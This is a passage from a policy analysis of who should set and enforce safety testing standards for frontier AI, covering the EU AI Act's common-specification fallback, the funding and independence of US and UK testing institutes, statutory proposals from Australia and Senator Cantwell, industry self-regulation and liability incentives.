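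Article 41 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission write a "common specification" itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and if no suitable standard is likely to be ready within a reasonable time. Providers that follow the specification are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Others must show that their own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it repeals its specification.

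This power could give companies a reason to settle. A company that benefits from having no standard normally gains by waiting, but not if delay would lead to a stricter rule written by officials. Companies have to believe the threat, though, and after JTC 21 missed its deadlines, EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Commission officials blamed the missed deadlines on a shortage of technical expertise, and they would need some of the same experts to write a specification.

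The Commission used a similar power in July 2022, when it issued common specifications for high-risk medical tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis. These were performance standards with minimum requirements for accuracy, which shows that a government can set pass marks when the measurements are well established. But they came nearly six weeks after the main law on medical tests began to apply, so a government fallback can also be late.

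Article 41 also covers the duties of general-purpose model providers, but the Commission must first request standards for those duties. By October 2026 it had not requested any, so there was no missed deadline to trigger the fallback.

Government supervision is a less drastic option because industry still writes the rules. An agency then approves or rejects them, as the SEC does with FINRA's rules. The agency can catch a lax threshold before it takes effect if it has the expertise to recognise one. But approval takes time, and an agency that answers to politicians may change a threshold for political reasons.

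### What the public institutes can check

CAISI has too little money to check every frontier model. Congress gave it $10 million, according to a funding letter from U.S. House members (2026), while NIST's budget slides (2026) list $11.0 million in funding and a request for $28.0 million for the 2027 financial year. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to expand it. These figures may count different funds. Testing ten models a year for five dangers each would cost €8 million in computing alone, at the €160,000 per test estimated earlier. METR raised about as much in commitments over six months as CAISI would receive in seven years.

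| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million to $15 million, depending on the source | About eight times CAISI's $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Recent publication | Stopped publishing test findings | Letter on growing risks, released at the Prime Minister's request |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The budget comparison comes from the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which also describes CAISI's staffing problems. In April the government dismissed a new director within days of hiring him. His successor resigned in July, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the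 President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move. The Associated Press reports that some people think it could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. CAISI's silence makes that fear harder to dismiss. Republican Senator Ted Budd had already written to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). If CAISI can't publish its test results, it can still inform the government, but no one else can use them to hold developers to account.

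The day before Budd's letter, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that another proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would protect CAISI from political influence and help it attract staff, but would increase its funding only slightly. To be an effective check, CAISI would also need a law that gives it access to models and protects its right to publish.

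Britain's institute is in a stronger position. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, without saying how much would go to testing. The institute is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. A developer could refuse, and the institute's warnings may reach the public only if ministers agree to release them.

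More money wouldn't settle how to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing even an agent that books a flight. Checking only whether it booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

### Statute first

Bill Gates wants governments to make safeguards compulsory. In August he dismissed the voluntary measures that the White House and industry were developing, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" He favours mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to create a pandemic. He also wants new national institutions and an international organisation that would borrow from nuclear inspections and aviation regulation, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*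 (2026).

Australia's plan would create legal duties, and so would a framework that Maria Cantwell published on 7 October, when she was the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee. The table uses accounts by Piper Alderman and MeriTalk.

| Question | Australia's plan | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets and enforces the rules? | Parliament legislates; a new regulator enforces, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute | NIST would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm |
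| Who tests? | Independent evaluators | Government and independent experts continuously; auditors before release |
| What must developers do? | Control security and serious risks, publish safety frameworks, follow updated standards | Give testers and auditors the access they need; disclose serious risks |
| Which incidents must they report? | Not yet defined; notice must be rapid | Dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards, loss of control over agents |
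| What was missing when it appeared? | Draft law, thresholds, starting date | Agreement in Congress |

Both plans address a developer's freedom to refuse, which a voluntary body can't do. Neither sets a pass mark. Cantwell's framework would leave the standards to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so it would need far more money than CAISI has. Australia hasn't said how evaluators' access would work when a developer claims the information is a trade secret.

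A legal duty also has little effect until someone enforces it. Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, and it can now fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. No enforcement action had been reported by late September 2026, according to NewsX's *‘AI Will Cause A Billion Deaths’*.

### Industry first, with or without a supervisor

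Supporters of industry standards argue that developers have the expertise and can act sooner than legislators. They can point to the US Senate, which left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive who now invests in technology companies, rejects self-regulation but gave another example at a conference in September. He said that the European Commission had proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and that lawmakers then retrofitted it instead of asking whether they needed a different law.

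Formal committees aren't clearly faster than legislatures. The AI Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication, while the first standard written for it took nearly 38 months from request to adoption. Consortia can be much quicker than either. Governments can also settle a policy quickly after an incident. Australia did so two months after OpenAI told it about the Medicare breach, though it had yet to publish a bill. A law can require access, reporting and an independent evaluation, and leave the test's tasks and thresholds to a body that revises them every few months.

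In *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, Constantin (2026) reports that Clegg wants baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every developer. Unlike Cantwell, he doesn't necessarily want testing before release. Testing after release would avoid delaying products, but it could come too late for an open model that people had already downloaded.

President Trump and other opponents of new rules say restrictions would give China the upper hand, while Gates thinks safeguards wouldn't dramatically hinder the industry (SABC News' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*). The size of the disadvantage depends on the rule. If task length doubles every four months, a 30-day review would put a developer about 16% behind where it would otherwise be. The lag would stay at 30 days as long as the review didn't slow development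 of the next model. A ban on training above some level of ability would create a much larger disadvantage, because the gap would keep growing.

Hassabis's original plan would put industry standards under a public supervisor, which is meant to keep the companies' speed while limiting their control. It also raises a competition problem. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of requests for antitrust exemptions, such as Amodei's, from companies that are also lobbying for new rules, and warned that people could see them as "moat digging". A supervisor that can reject rules for excluding competitors would address part of his concern.

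Elon Musk of xAI has suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. They have the skill to do this, and a rival has good reason to look hard for faults. But a rival may also exaggerate the faults it finds, or learn trade secrets. If the same few companies tested one another every year, each might go easy on the others in the hope of getting the same treatment.

### No new body

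Zuckerberg, who opposes any common body, argues that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. A company that causes a serious accident can lose customers and face lawsuits, and California's case against OpenAI shows that a state can sue under existing law. Relying on these incentives avoids both a slow committee and a cartel. It works best when victims can identify the company responsible and the company can pay for the damage, and neither is likely after a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help. Existing incentives also didn't lead OpenAI to stop the tests after the warnings in May and June, even though it came forward within days of the Hugging Face attack.
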